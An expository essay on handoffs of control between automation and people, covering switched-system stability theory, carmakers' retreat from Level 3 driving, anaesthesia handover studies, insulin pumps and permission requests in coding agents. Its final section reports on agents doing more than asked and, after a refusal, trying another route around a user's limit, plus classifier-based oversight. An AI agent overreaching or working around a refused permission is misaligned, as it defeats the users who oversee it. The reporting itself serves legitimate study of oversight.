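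Neighbouring handoffs can sometimes be combined. Suppose a motorway has two sets of roadworks 2 km apart, and the car cannot drive itself through either. If the car takes control back between them, the trip has four handoffs: to the driver, to the car, to the driver and to the car again. If the driver keeps control until the end of the second set, there are two, but the driver has to drive the 2 km in between. This option probably has the smallest drawback of the five, but it works only if the system has information about what lies ahead.

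The last option is to ask a remote person for advice without handing over control. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes such an interface for drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset that shows the fleet on a miniature 3D model of the site. To get a drone past an obstacle, the operator can fly it by hand or move its waypoints and leave the flying to the autopilot. Moving a waypoint doesn't require a feel for how the aircraft is handling, and the drone stays under control while the operator thinks.

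Advice can still be wrong, and it helps only with problems that can wait. Giving it also takes attention. In a simulated inspection, six professional pilots could supervise five to ten drones and still keep track of what was happening. With more drones, they tended to stop following the fleet and just react to alerts, so people who only advise an automated system can also lose track of what it is doing.

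### Switching back and forth

Some handoffs exist only because of a badly chosen threshold. Suppose a car hands control to the driver when its confidence in the lane markings falls below 80 percent and takes control back when confidence rises above 80 percent. On a worn road where confidence hovers around 80 percent, the car could switch several times a minute. Each switch looks reasonable on its own, but each is another chance to fail, and the driver may lose track of whether the car is steering.

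Engineers have two standard ways to prevent repeated switching. Hysteresis puts a gap between the thresholds, so that the car might hand over below 70 percent and take control back only above 90 percent. A minimum dwell time prevents another switch for a fixed period after each one. Both methods merge neighbouring handoffs without requiring a prediction of what lies ahead.

Rapid switching can do harm even when every controller is good and every transfer is perfect. Take a system with two errors, *x* and *y*, that should both be zero, and two controllers that change them at these rates per second:

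| Controller | Rate of change of *x* | Rate of change of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | −*x* + 10*y* | −100*x* − *y* |
| B | −*x* + 100*y* | −10*x* − *y* |

Either controller works by itself. Errors swing back and forth about five times a second, and the swings shrink by 63 percent every second. But A turns an error of 1 in *x* into an error of about 3 in *y* before bringing it back, and B turns an error in *y* into one about three times as large in *x*. If the system starts under A with an error in *x* and switches controllers every 0.05 seconds, each switch happens at the peak of a swing. The error roughly triples each time, and after half a second it is about 60,000 times as large as at the start.

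Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that slow enough switching always prevents this. They limit the number of switches *N* in any period of length *T*:

*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *T*/*τ*

Here *τ* is the average dwell time, and *N*₀, the "chatter bound", allows for an occasional burst of quick switches. For any family of stable linear controllers whose errors all die away at some minimum rate, there is a value of *τ* above which the errors shrink exponentially, whatever the order of the switches and however large the chatter bound. (The theorem also requires the family to be compact, which any finite set of controllers is.)

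The proof rests on giving each controller its own measure of error. For A, a suitable measure is 10*x*² + *y*², which shrinks in proportion to e^(−2*t*) for as long as A is in control. For B it is *x*² + 10*y*², which shrinks at the same rate under B. Changing controller means changing measure, and one measure is never more than ten times the other. After *N* switches in *T* seconds, the error measure is therefore at most 10ᴺ × e^(−2*T*) times its starting value. Putting in the limit on *N* gives

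10^(*N*₀) × e^((ln 10/*τ* − 2)*T*)

This shrinks over time if *τ* is greater than (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds.

In this example the limit is almost exact. Switches every 1.142 seconds, again timed for the worst point of the swing, still make the error grow by nearly 1 percent each time. Faster switching can sometimes shrink the error, as it does at one switch every 0.099 seconds, when each controller completes exactly half a swing. No sensible designer would rely on hitting that timing. The theorem is useful because the timing doesn't matter when switches are further apart than the limit.

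Hespanha and Morse also show that hysteresis can keep switching slow on average, even with noisy measurements. A supervisor scores each of *m* candidate controllers on its recent errors and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest score. The average dwell time is then at least ln(1 + *h*)/(2*λm*), where *λ* sets how fast old errors fade from the score. With two controllers, an *h* of 0.5 and a *λ* of 0.1 per second, this minimum is about one second. Doubling the number of candidates halves the minimum, which is a small argument for having fewer modes.

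Hespanha and Morse point out that a fixed minimum dwell time can keep the wrong controller in charge, and that in a nonlinear system the errors can grow without limit before the waiting time is over. In a car, the same rule could stop a driver from taking the wheel. It seems much safer to apply the waiting time only before the automation takes back control, and to let a person take over at any moment.

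### What the theorem leaves out about people

The theorem shows that a system made of good parts can fail because of how often it switches between them, and that this failure can be fixed. It does not show that people perform better with fewer handoffs. It assumes that every controller is stable as soon as it takes over, but a driver who has just looked up from a film may not be. It also assumes that A behaves the same way every time, but a person gets tired, learns and forgets.

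Delay is a further problem. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* studies linear systems in which both the measurements and the switching signal reach the controller late. Its stability guarantee requires an upper limit on the delays and a lower limit on the average dwell time. People are slow to notice that they have control, so a dwell time calculated without accounting for delays could be too short for them.

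The guarantee also applies only in the long run. A chatter bound of five permits five switches 0.05 seconds apart, which would multiply the error in the example by about 250. The error would eventually die away, but a real car would have left the road by then.

Finally, the timescales are very different. The example requires an average of more than 1.15 seconds between switches, and any slower rate also satisfies the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore doesn't help determine whether a driver should take over once a day or once a month, which is the harder question for most designers.

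### Putting a price on each switch

A dwell time limits how often control may change hands, but it does not determine whether a particular change is worth making. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a method that makes this decision by penalizing both poor control and every attempt to transfer authority. It finds the policy with the lowest expected total penalty over a whole task.

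Flip-Team also allows for a person who may not act. If the machine has not requested help, the person takes over only with probability *p*ₖ, the "override propensity" at step *k* of the task. (This is separate from the failure probability *p*.) If human control would save *D* over the rest of the task and the person's switching cost is *h*, an override is worthwhile when *p*ₖ × *D* is at least *h*. With a switching cost of 0.3, an attentive person with a propensity of 0.7 should step in when the saving is at least 0.43, but for a distracted person with a propensity of 0.3 it has to be at least 1.

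In this model, a handoff always goes through if the machine also requests it, but this adds the machine's own switching cost, *a*. The one-sided override is worth using only if the person's propensity to step in is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 when *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2. If the person is less likely than that to step in, the machine should not wait for an override.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the policy on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height in three seconds. The simulated human controlled the drone faster than the automation did but incurred a higher penalty. They compared Flip-Team with each controller acting alone and with a rule that gave control to the human whenever the tracking error exceeded a threshold.

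| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 percent lower than with the human alone and 11 percent lower than with the automation alone. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 percent, which do not match these results. The threshold rule had the highest cost, which Banik and Hovakimyan attribute to unnecessary transitions. But Flip-Team switched about twice as often as the rule did, so the number of switches can't be the whole explanation. Bad timing is a likelier one, because the rule doesn't account for the override propensity, and the drone's error is largest at the start, when the simulated human is least likely to respond.

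This is a useful counterexample to the idea that fewer switches are always better, but weak evidence about real people. The human was modeled by a formula, and Banik and Hovakimyan chose its attention levels and the penalties for switching by hand. An average of 1.8 switches in three seconds is also far more than a person could manage.

The method could still help with decisions like the one about the two sets of roadworks. Suppose, for illustration, that one handoff in 1,000 leads to an uncaught failure, and that each such failure does 10,000 units of harm. Each handoff then does ten units of harm on average. Letting the automation take control back for the 2 km between the roadworks adds two handoffs. It is worthwhile only if automated driving over that distance is worth more than 20 units, which seems unlikely when the driver gets only a minute or so of rest.

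### Simplifying the handoffs that remain

Designers can start by reducing the number of modes. Cutting ten modes to five reduces the possible moves between them from 90 to 20. With fewer modes, people also have fewer rules to remember and fewer ways to be wrong about which one applies.

Experiments with airline pilots show that even skilled users lose track of modes. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, Sarter and Woods (1994) asked 20 airline pilots to fly a trip in a part-task simulator of a Boeing 737-300. They designed the trip's events around known trouble spots in the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its planned route. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the events exposed gaps in their understanding of it and their awareness of what it was doing. Sarter and Woods judged that these gaps could matter in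 abnormal situations when time was short.

*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000) describes a follow-up study in which 18 pilots flew a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, a more automated aircraft. Mode errors still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the automation could do more without instruction.

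Both samples were small, and a scenario built around trouble spots will produce more errors than an ordinary flight, so the results don't show how often errors occur in normal operations. The experiments are good evidence that training and experience do not eliminate mode confusion. But neither compared a cockpit with many modes to a similar one with few, so they are only indirect evidence that removing modes would reduce the confusion.

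A handoff is also simpler if fewer functions are handed over at once. FleetScape lets the operator fly only one drone by hand at a time, because flying through a camera view is demanding. The others continue by themselves and can resolve conflicts between their routes, hold position or return home. The display marks the manually flown drone the same way in every view. An early version also centred, rotated and zoomed in on the selected drone automatically, but pilots said this made them lose sight of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom.

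Splitting a job can go wrong if its parts depend on each other. A single drone is a sensible unit to hand over because an operator can fly it without flying the rest. Steering and speed are much harder to separate. The accidental Autopilot overrides passed only steering to the driver, and that handoff was harder to understand than a full one, even though it transferred less.

The same reasoning supports making every takeover control do the same thing. A driver needs several controls, since nobody can predict whether a startled person will brake, grab the wheel or press a button. If each one gave the driver control of both steering and speed, the driver would not have to remember which control does what. The drawback is that an accidental tug on the wheel would then switch off both automated steering and automated speed control. The driver would be more likely to notice, because the car would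 start to slow down, but would also have more to do.

### Carmakers and Level 3

Level 3 cars are a natural test of whether an industry will accept a critical handoff in a product. In 2026, several companies that had invested in them changed their plans.

Mercedes-Benz was the first to meet the international requirements for Level 3, in December 2021, and sold Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022. It left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Buyers had to pay for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes had also ended its contract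 with the lidar supplier.

Accounts differ on whether Mercedes will abandon Level 3. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, reports that it plans to skip to Level 4, based on remarks by its technology chief, Jörg Burzer. Auto.cz reports the same remarks alongside other company statements. In June, the head of driver assistance said that Mercedes was not giving up on Level 3, and in October Burzer himself described a new version as a possible step in the coming years. The new version would work at up to 130 km/h but has no launch date. Auto.cz's fuller account is more convincing, and it suggests that Level 3 is delayed. Burzer expects Level 4 in the company's production cars only after 2030.

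For now, Mercedes is promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Early access in California starts in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 when it updated the 7 Series. Its research chief, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low for the system to be profitable, and that BMW would return to higher levels of automation when it had a feasible business model. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) shows that BMW also cited weak demand in November, when development was still under way. BMW had listed the option at €5,110 in Germany, while the Level 2 system that replaces it costs €1,450 on the iX3.

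Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, said in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for use, but later shelved it. The company says the technology is still available but concedes that it never reached the market, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

As of January 2026, Ford was going ahead with plans to offer Level 3 on certain highways from 2028, as an extra on an electric platform whose first model has a target price of $30,000, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) confirms that drivers will have to retake control when the car prompts them, so the critical handoff remains.

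China's government first cleared a Level 3 car in December 2025. In October 2026, Volkswagen's Chinese arm received a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, but not to sell them (Electrek, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). It wants the technology to be ready by 2027. Chinese brands such as BYD and Leapmotor include advanced Level 2 systems in the price of their cars, which puts pressure on foreign rivals that charge a subscription.

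GM also plans to launch its eyes-off system in 2028, but it rejects the Level 3 label that earlier coverage used. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." He sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that don't, and says GM intends to skip it.

### Whether safety was the reason

The companies' explanations for retreating from Level 3 do not suggest that they found handoffs dangerous. In the statements above, Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis cite cost, weak demand and limited usefulness, and none of them says that drivers were failing to take over safely. A company might have commercial reasons not to mention such a problem, but its silence is very weak evidence that the problem exists.

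Liability is a separate reason, though it often takes the form of a cost. According to an S&P Global analysis, the manufacturer is liable when a Level 3 system is active, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. That gives the manufacturer a motive to keep the operating domain narrow. It also raises the cost of testing and documentation, as auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* explains in BMW's case. In the United States, however, a law journal article cited by Reuters describes responsibility for a Level 3 crash as unsettled and warns that the technology may never reach the market without a quick regulatory solution.

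Regulation limits demand as well. International rules now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to adopt them. S&P Global says few have, and gives Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples. Drivers in countries that have not adopted the rules would be paying for a feature they could seldom use.

Handoffs probably do contribute indirectly to the weak demand. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons that the first Level 3 systems disappointed customers. A narrow operating domain makes a system less useful and also makes it hand back control more often. Either would be a good reason not to buy an option that cost several thousand euros, so it is hard to tell how much of the disappointment was due to the handoffs themselves.

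The safety argument comes mainly from people outside these three companies. Reuters reports that some executives and experts consider passing control back and forth between car and driver unworkable or unsafe. Anderson's argument for skipping Level 3 is the closest a carmaker comes to giving the handoff as a reason for its design.

The switch to Level 2 may even make handoffs less safe, because the driver may get no warning. BMW's camera reduces that risk by checking that the driver is watching the road, but the driver still has to spot the stationary truck.

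GM's approach could do more, if it works, but its cars will still have handoffs at launch. NDTV Profit's *GM Is Getting Back Into Self-Driving Cars With 2028 Cadillac SUV* reported in 2025 that the system would disengage on local roads, so every trip that uses it and ends away from a highway will include at least one handoff. Whether that handoff is critical depends on what the car does if the driver is still watching a film at the off-ramp.

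## Does having fewer handoffs improve reliability?

The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to two versions of the same automated system, one that often hands control to a person and one that rarely does, and count the accidents. None of the studies below did this. Accidents are rare, so the experiment would have to be very large. It would also be hard to interpret, because the version with fewer handoffs has to do something else when the other version hands over, and that could explain any difference in accidents.

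Evidence from operating theatres, insulin pumps and software agents partly answers this question. The only large randomized trial among the three examined handovers between anaesthetists, not between people and automated systems. Insulin pumps do hand control to their wearers, but the pumps with fewer handoffs also differ in other ways. Software agents ask people for permission, and one developer has measured how many dangerous requests people refuse.

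### Anaesthetists who change during surgery

During an operation, an anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious, breathing and stable. If the operation runs past the end of the anaesthetist's shift, a colleague takes over and has to learn the patient's condition, the drugs already given and the surgeon's plans while the surgery continues. This handoff is much easier than most handoffs from a machine, because the receiver is awake and trained, there is usually no emergency, and the sender can answer questions. Serious harm from these handoffs would therefore suggest that handoffs from cars to drivers are also dangerous, but a lack of harm would be only weak evidence that they are safe.

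*Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* (Saager, Hesler and colleagues, 2014) analysed 135,810 operations at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Among patients who kept the same anaesthesia staff throughout, 8.8 percent died in hospital or had a major complication. The rate was 11.6 percent with one handover, 14.2 with two, 17.0 with three and 21.2 with four or more.

Most of that rise can't be due to the handovers. When Saager and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and health and the surgery's type, start time and length, each extra handover raised the odds of a bad outcome by only 8 percent. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Four handovers at 8 percent each would multiply the odds by 1.36, but in the raw figures the odds are 2.8 times as high with four or more handovers as with none.

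Researchers in Ontario found a stronger link in a larger group of patients. Patients whose anaesthetist changed had higher rates of death and major complications, even after adjustment, according to a summary on a US government patient-safety site (AHRQ PSNet, *Association between handover of anesthesia care and adverse postoperative outcomes*). Of the 313,066 patients, 1.9 percent had a complete handover. They were 45 percent more likely than the others to die within 30 days and 25 percent more likely to have a major complication, according to a review of 14 studies (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*). *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which covers 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, also links handovers to more deaths at 30 days and at one year.

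### Why long operations could produce the link

In all of these studies, hospitals decided which patients had a handover, and they didn't decide at random. A six-hour operation is more likely than a one-hour operation to run past the end of a shift, and also more likely to lead to complications, whoever gives the anaesthetic. The length of the operation is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause (the handover) and the outcome (complications).

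A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all operations are short, with a 10 percent chance of a handover and a 10 percent chance of complications. The other half are long, with a 50 percent chance of a handover and a 20 percent chance of complications. Suppose also that handovers have no effect on complications. Even so, 18.3 percent of patients with a handover will have complications, compared with 13.6 percent of those without one.

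The figures from two hospitals run by Emory University look rather like this. O’Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, examined 12,111 operations there. Adverse events followed 19.6 percent of the operations in which the senior anaesthetist changed and 13.3 percent of the others. But the operations with a change lasted 246 minutes on average, and the others lasted 131. The link almost disappeared once the analysis took this into account:

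| What the analysis adjusted for | Odds ratio for an adverse event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 1.41 to 1.77 |
| Age, sex and general health | 1.51 | 1.35 to 1.70 |
| The same, plus the length, complexity and timing of the operation | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.19 |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In the last row, it includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and the 1.08 that Saager and colleagues found. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, although the title of the later one suggests they do.

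Adjusting for the length of an operation can hide some of the harm from a bad handover if the handover made the operation longer. Complications can also lead to handovers, as when a patient starts to bleed, the surgery overruns and the anaesthetist's shift ends. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the total length of each operation. Other confounders could make handovers look safer than they are. Zou and colleagues write that anaesthetists increasingly avoid handing over during complex or urgent operations, which would leave the easier patients in the handover group.

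### The HandiCAP trial

Random assignment solves these problems by making long and difficult operations about equally common in both groups. Meersch and colleagues (2022) report such a trial, HandiCAP, in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*. At 12 German centres, 1,817 adults in poor health who were due for major surgery of at least two hours were randomly assigned either to a complete handover or to the same anaesthetist throughout. Half of the first handovers took place within 144 minutes of the start of anaesthesia.

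Within 30 days, 30 percent of the patients in the handover group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 33 percent in the other group. In the handover group 2.1 percent of patients died, compared with 3.4 percent in the other group, and 22 percent of patients in each group had serious complications. None of the differences was statistically significant. The odds ratio for the main outcome was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.10.

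This is strong evidence against a large harm. For deaths alone, the trial's interval runs from 0.34 to 1.10, which excludes the 45 percent increase seen in Ontario, at least among patients like these. But the trial can't rule out an effect as small as the one at the Cleveland Clinic, where the odds ratio was 1.08, because that is just inside the interval for the main outcome. A trial would need roughly 24,000 patients, about 13 times as many as Meersch and colleagues enrolled, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small if complications were as common as in HandiCAP.

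Zou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that handovers raise the combined risk of death and complications by 44 percent, an average over eight studies that include the trial. For the Ontario study they list only separate figures for deaths, complications and readmissions. These are the adjusted odds ratios that they list for the other seven:

| Operations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
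|---|---|---|
| 135,810 non-cardiac (Cleveland Clinic) | 1.08 per handover | 1.05 to 1.10 |
| 927 colorectal | 1.44 | 1.09 to 1.91 |
| 140,754 of various kinds | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.02 |
| 12,111 of various kinds (Emory) | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.19 |
| 78,321 on children | 0.92 | 0.75 to 1.13 |
| 121,077 non-cardiac | 1.09 | 1.05 to 1.12 |
| 1,772 major (HandiCAP) | 0.89 | 0.72 to 1.10 |

The figures in the table can't average 1.44, because that is the highest of them and comes from the smallest study. The Ontario results could not raise the average that far either. The calculation may have included some unadjusted figures, such as the raw rates at Emory, which differ by 47 percent. The table suggests a small effect or none, with the two clearest signs of harm at 8 and 9 percent.

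In the study of 140,754 operations, the odds of a bad outcome were about 7 percent lower when the anaesthetist took a break, although a break involves two handoffs, one to a colleague and one back. Rest may explain this, or the colleague may notice something the first anaesthetist missed. Anaesthetists may also avoid taking breaks when the patient is doing badly, which would be the same kind of confounding in reverse. Saager and colleagues did not count breaks of less than 40 minutes for residents and nurse anaesthetists, reasoning that somebody who already knows the patient is in a different position from somebody who has just arrived.

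A handover risks losing information, but it also replaces a tired clinician with a fresh one. HandiCAP compared a fresh anaesthetist who had just been briefed with one who knew the patient but had been working for hours. If the two effects roughly cancel out, the trial would show no difference even though every handover loses some information. Neither the Cleveland Clinic nor the German centres used a standard handover procedure, so the results don't apply to hospitals that use structured reports such as I-PASS.

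### Insulin pumps that return control to the wearer

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. The Medtronic MiniMed 670G was the first commercially approved pump to automate part of insulin dosing. According to the review *Current Diabetes Technology*, its automatic mode uses a glucose sensor to adjust the background dose every five minutes. Engineers call the system a "hybrid" because the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. The wearer also has to check the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompts for one.

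When the pump drops out of automatic mode, it hands control of the background dose back to the wearer. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* followed children aged 7 to 13 at home for three months and counted an average of 5.8 exits per child per week, a rate of about 300 a year. Prolonged high glucose was one of the main causes. Automatic mode was on for a median of 80.6 percent of the time. At that rate, each exit left the family without automation for about five and a half hours on average.

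No child had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis in roughly 8,900 exits, a count estimated from the study's weekly average. If the exits were independent, the chance that an exit leads to one of these emergencies was probably below one in 3,000. This is one of the few estimates of *p* that comes from real handoffs from a machine to a person, but it is rough. The exits came from about a hundred children, so they were not really independent, and parents had agreed to be involved. The children also had 76 episodes of severe high glucose, a less immediate danger, though the daily rate was lower than in the run-in phase before the main study.

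The result is also less surprising given that most of these handoffs are not critical. Glucose usually drifts slowly enough that a parent who misses the first alert can still act on a later one. The pump also has a good fallback, with a protection that the Predator's fallback at Nogales lacked. The pump can stop the insulin up to half an hour before a predicted low, even in manual mode, so leaving automated mode doesn't disable this feature.

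So many exits from automatic mode are more likely to create extra work than emergencies. Each time, somebody has to stop what they are doing, on top of 14 routine finger pricks a week. Some people will decide that automatic mode isn't worth the trouble, but a three-month trial is a poor way to find out how many, because its participants volunteered and know they are being monitored. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* attributes the children's slightly higher use of automatic mode, compared with adolescents' 75.8 percent, mostly to parental supervision.

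### Fewer exits or a better algorithm?

Medtronic's next system, the 780G, has fewer alarms and is simpler to operate, according to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports on the FLAIR study, which compared the two systems in adolescents and young adults. With the newer system, participants spent more time in the target glucose range, spent about the same time below it, and received fewer alerts.

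This evidence leaves several gaps in the argument that fewer handoffs make a system more reliable. An alert may require only a finger prick, so it is not the same as an exit. Time in range measures everyday control, not emergencies. Medtronic also changed the dosing. According to *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, the 780G automatically gives extra doses when glucose is high, which the 670G could not do. It also lets users choose a target as low as 5.5 millimoles per litre, whereas the older pump's target was fixed at 6.7.

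Fewer exits from automatic mode and better glucose control are hard to separate because one probably causes the other. If prolonged high glucose makes a pump leave automatic mode, a pump that corrects high glucose by itself will leave it less often. Better control may therefore be the cause of the fewer exits rather than the result.

A rough calculation suggests that eliminating the 670G's exits from automatic mode would have raised time in range only slightly. In the pump's main trial, adolescents raised their time in range from 60 to 67 percent, with automatic mode on for 75.8 percent of the time. If they did no better than before when it was off, their time in range with it on was about 69 percent, so never leaving automatic mode would have gained them only two more percentage points. For adults, who went from 69 to 74 percent and used automatic mode 88 percent of the time, the same calculation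 gives less than one point. The estimate is imprecise because the pump often left automatic mode when glucose was already high, and those hours would have been difficult for anyone to manage. Still, it suggests that any large gain from the newer system came mainly from better dosing.

A fairer test would give two groups the new dosing algorithm, one with the old rules for leaving automatic mode and the other with the new rules. This would isolate the effect of the handoffs. The manufacturer could do this in software, but it would need good reasons to think the old rules are safe with the new algorithm.

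### Software agents that ask for approval

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by running commands and editing files. Many agents stop before certain steps and ask the user for permission. This hands the decision to the user, who hands control back to the agent by answering. The handoff is critical if, for example, the step would delete a database that has no backup.

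Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The important number is the share of dangerous requests that people approve.

Anthropic tried to measure this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a separate automated check, called a classifier, judges each action before the agent takes it. The classifier blocked 937 commands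 (89 percent).

The number of earlier requests seemed to affect how often testers refused dangerous commands. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Developers call this approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

This is the most direct evidence that people handle each handoff better when there are fewer of them. However, testers who click quickly without reading would also get through more requests, so unless Anthropic randomized the number of earlier requests, some of the decline may come from which testers were still clicking and not from fatigue. Even a design that cut requests enough to keep everybody as fresh as they were at the start would let through 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

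### Automation bias

Automation bias probably contributed to how much people missed early on, which fatigue can't explain. It is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly, sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view. It can lead people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) or to miss problems because the system didn't point them out (errors of omission). Permission requests make errors of commission more likely because the agent has already chosen the command, and approving it takes one key press, while refusing it means working out what is wrong.

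The second kind occurs when the agent doesn't ask. In interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the folders users had opened to them. The agents crossed no permission boundary, so a user who relied on permission requests to reveal trouble had no request to react to. One interviewee refused several requests, found that the agent tried another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

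In automation bias, unlike mode confusion, the person knows who is deciding. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias, because a person who trusts the agent too much may approve even the only request of the day without checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to oversee the agent while pursuing their own goal, and that people tend to make routine decisions quickly and by intuition.

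The way a request is presented can make the bias worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the request was uninformative, typically showing the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

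### Do fewer, better-chosen requests catch more?

Of the 105 cases, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically, in some cases by switching off permission requests because they faced hundreds in a session. This seems to be common. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Too many requests can therefore lead users to remove the handoffs entirely. For software agents, this may be a better argument for fewer requests than fatigue, because it doesn't depend on small changes in attention.

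One way for an agent to ask for approval less often is to work in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut approval requests by 84 percent. A correctly configured sandbox removes the handoffs that matter least.

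Another way to reduce handoffs is to ask users to approve the whole plan instead of every step. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This is encouraging because it shows that people do push back on some requests. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. A plan also doesn't show exactly which commands the agent will run later.

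The remaining option is to ask only about risky actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending every action for review was less safe than sending fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning or a further confirmation if it can't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets out a comparison of approval for every action, automated review, and rules that users write in advance. It measures how much overreach each method blocks, how often the method interrupts people, and how much of their time it takes. These should be measured together because a method can do well on one by doing badly on the others.

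Anthropic has gone furthest with automated review. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Auto mode sends each action to a classifier instead of to the user. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

The company also compared the two approaches in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison has the same weakness as the surgical records, because users chose which mode to work in. Someone about to change a live database may well prefer to approve each step, and Anthropic recommends reviewing such changes by hand.

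The experiment with the testers is better evidence, but it is a company's study of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The classifier has limits too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss easily.

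The testers' results suggest that adding a human check behind the classifier would help little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

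People may do better when they choose when to take control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an Anthropic study suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. An interruption is also a handoff, but the person starts it, presumably after noticing something. It is unknown whether these users catch more errors than those who answer every request, and they may just be better programmers.

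### What takes the handoff's place

Removing a handoff leaves someone or something else in control, and in all three fields the benefit depends on how good that substitute is. The classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86 percent, so taking the decision away from people helped a great deal. In HandiCAP, the anaesthetist stayed on instead of handing over, and patients did about equally well either way. With the insulin pumps, the substitute was a better dosing algorithm, which probably would have helped whether or not it reduced the exits.

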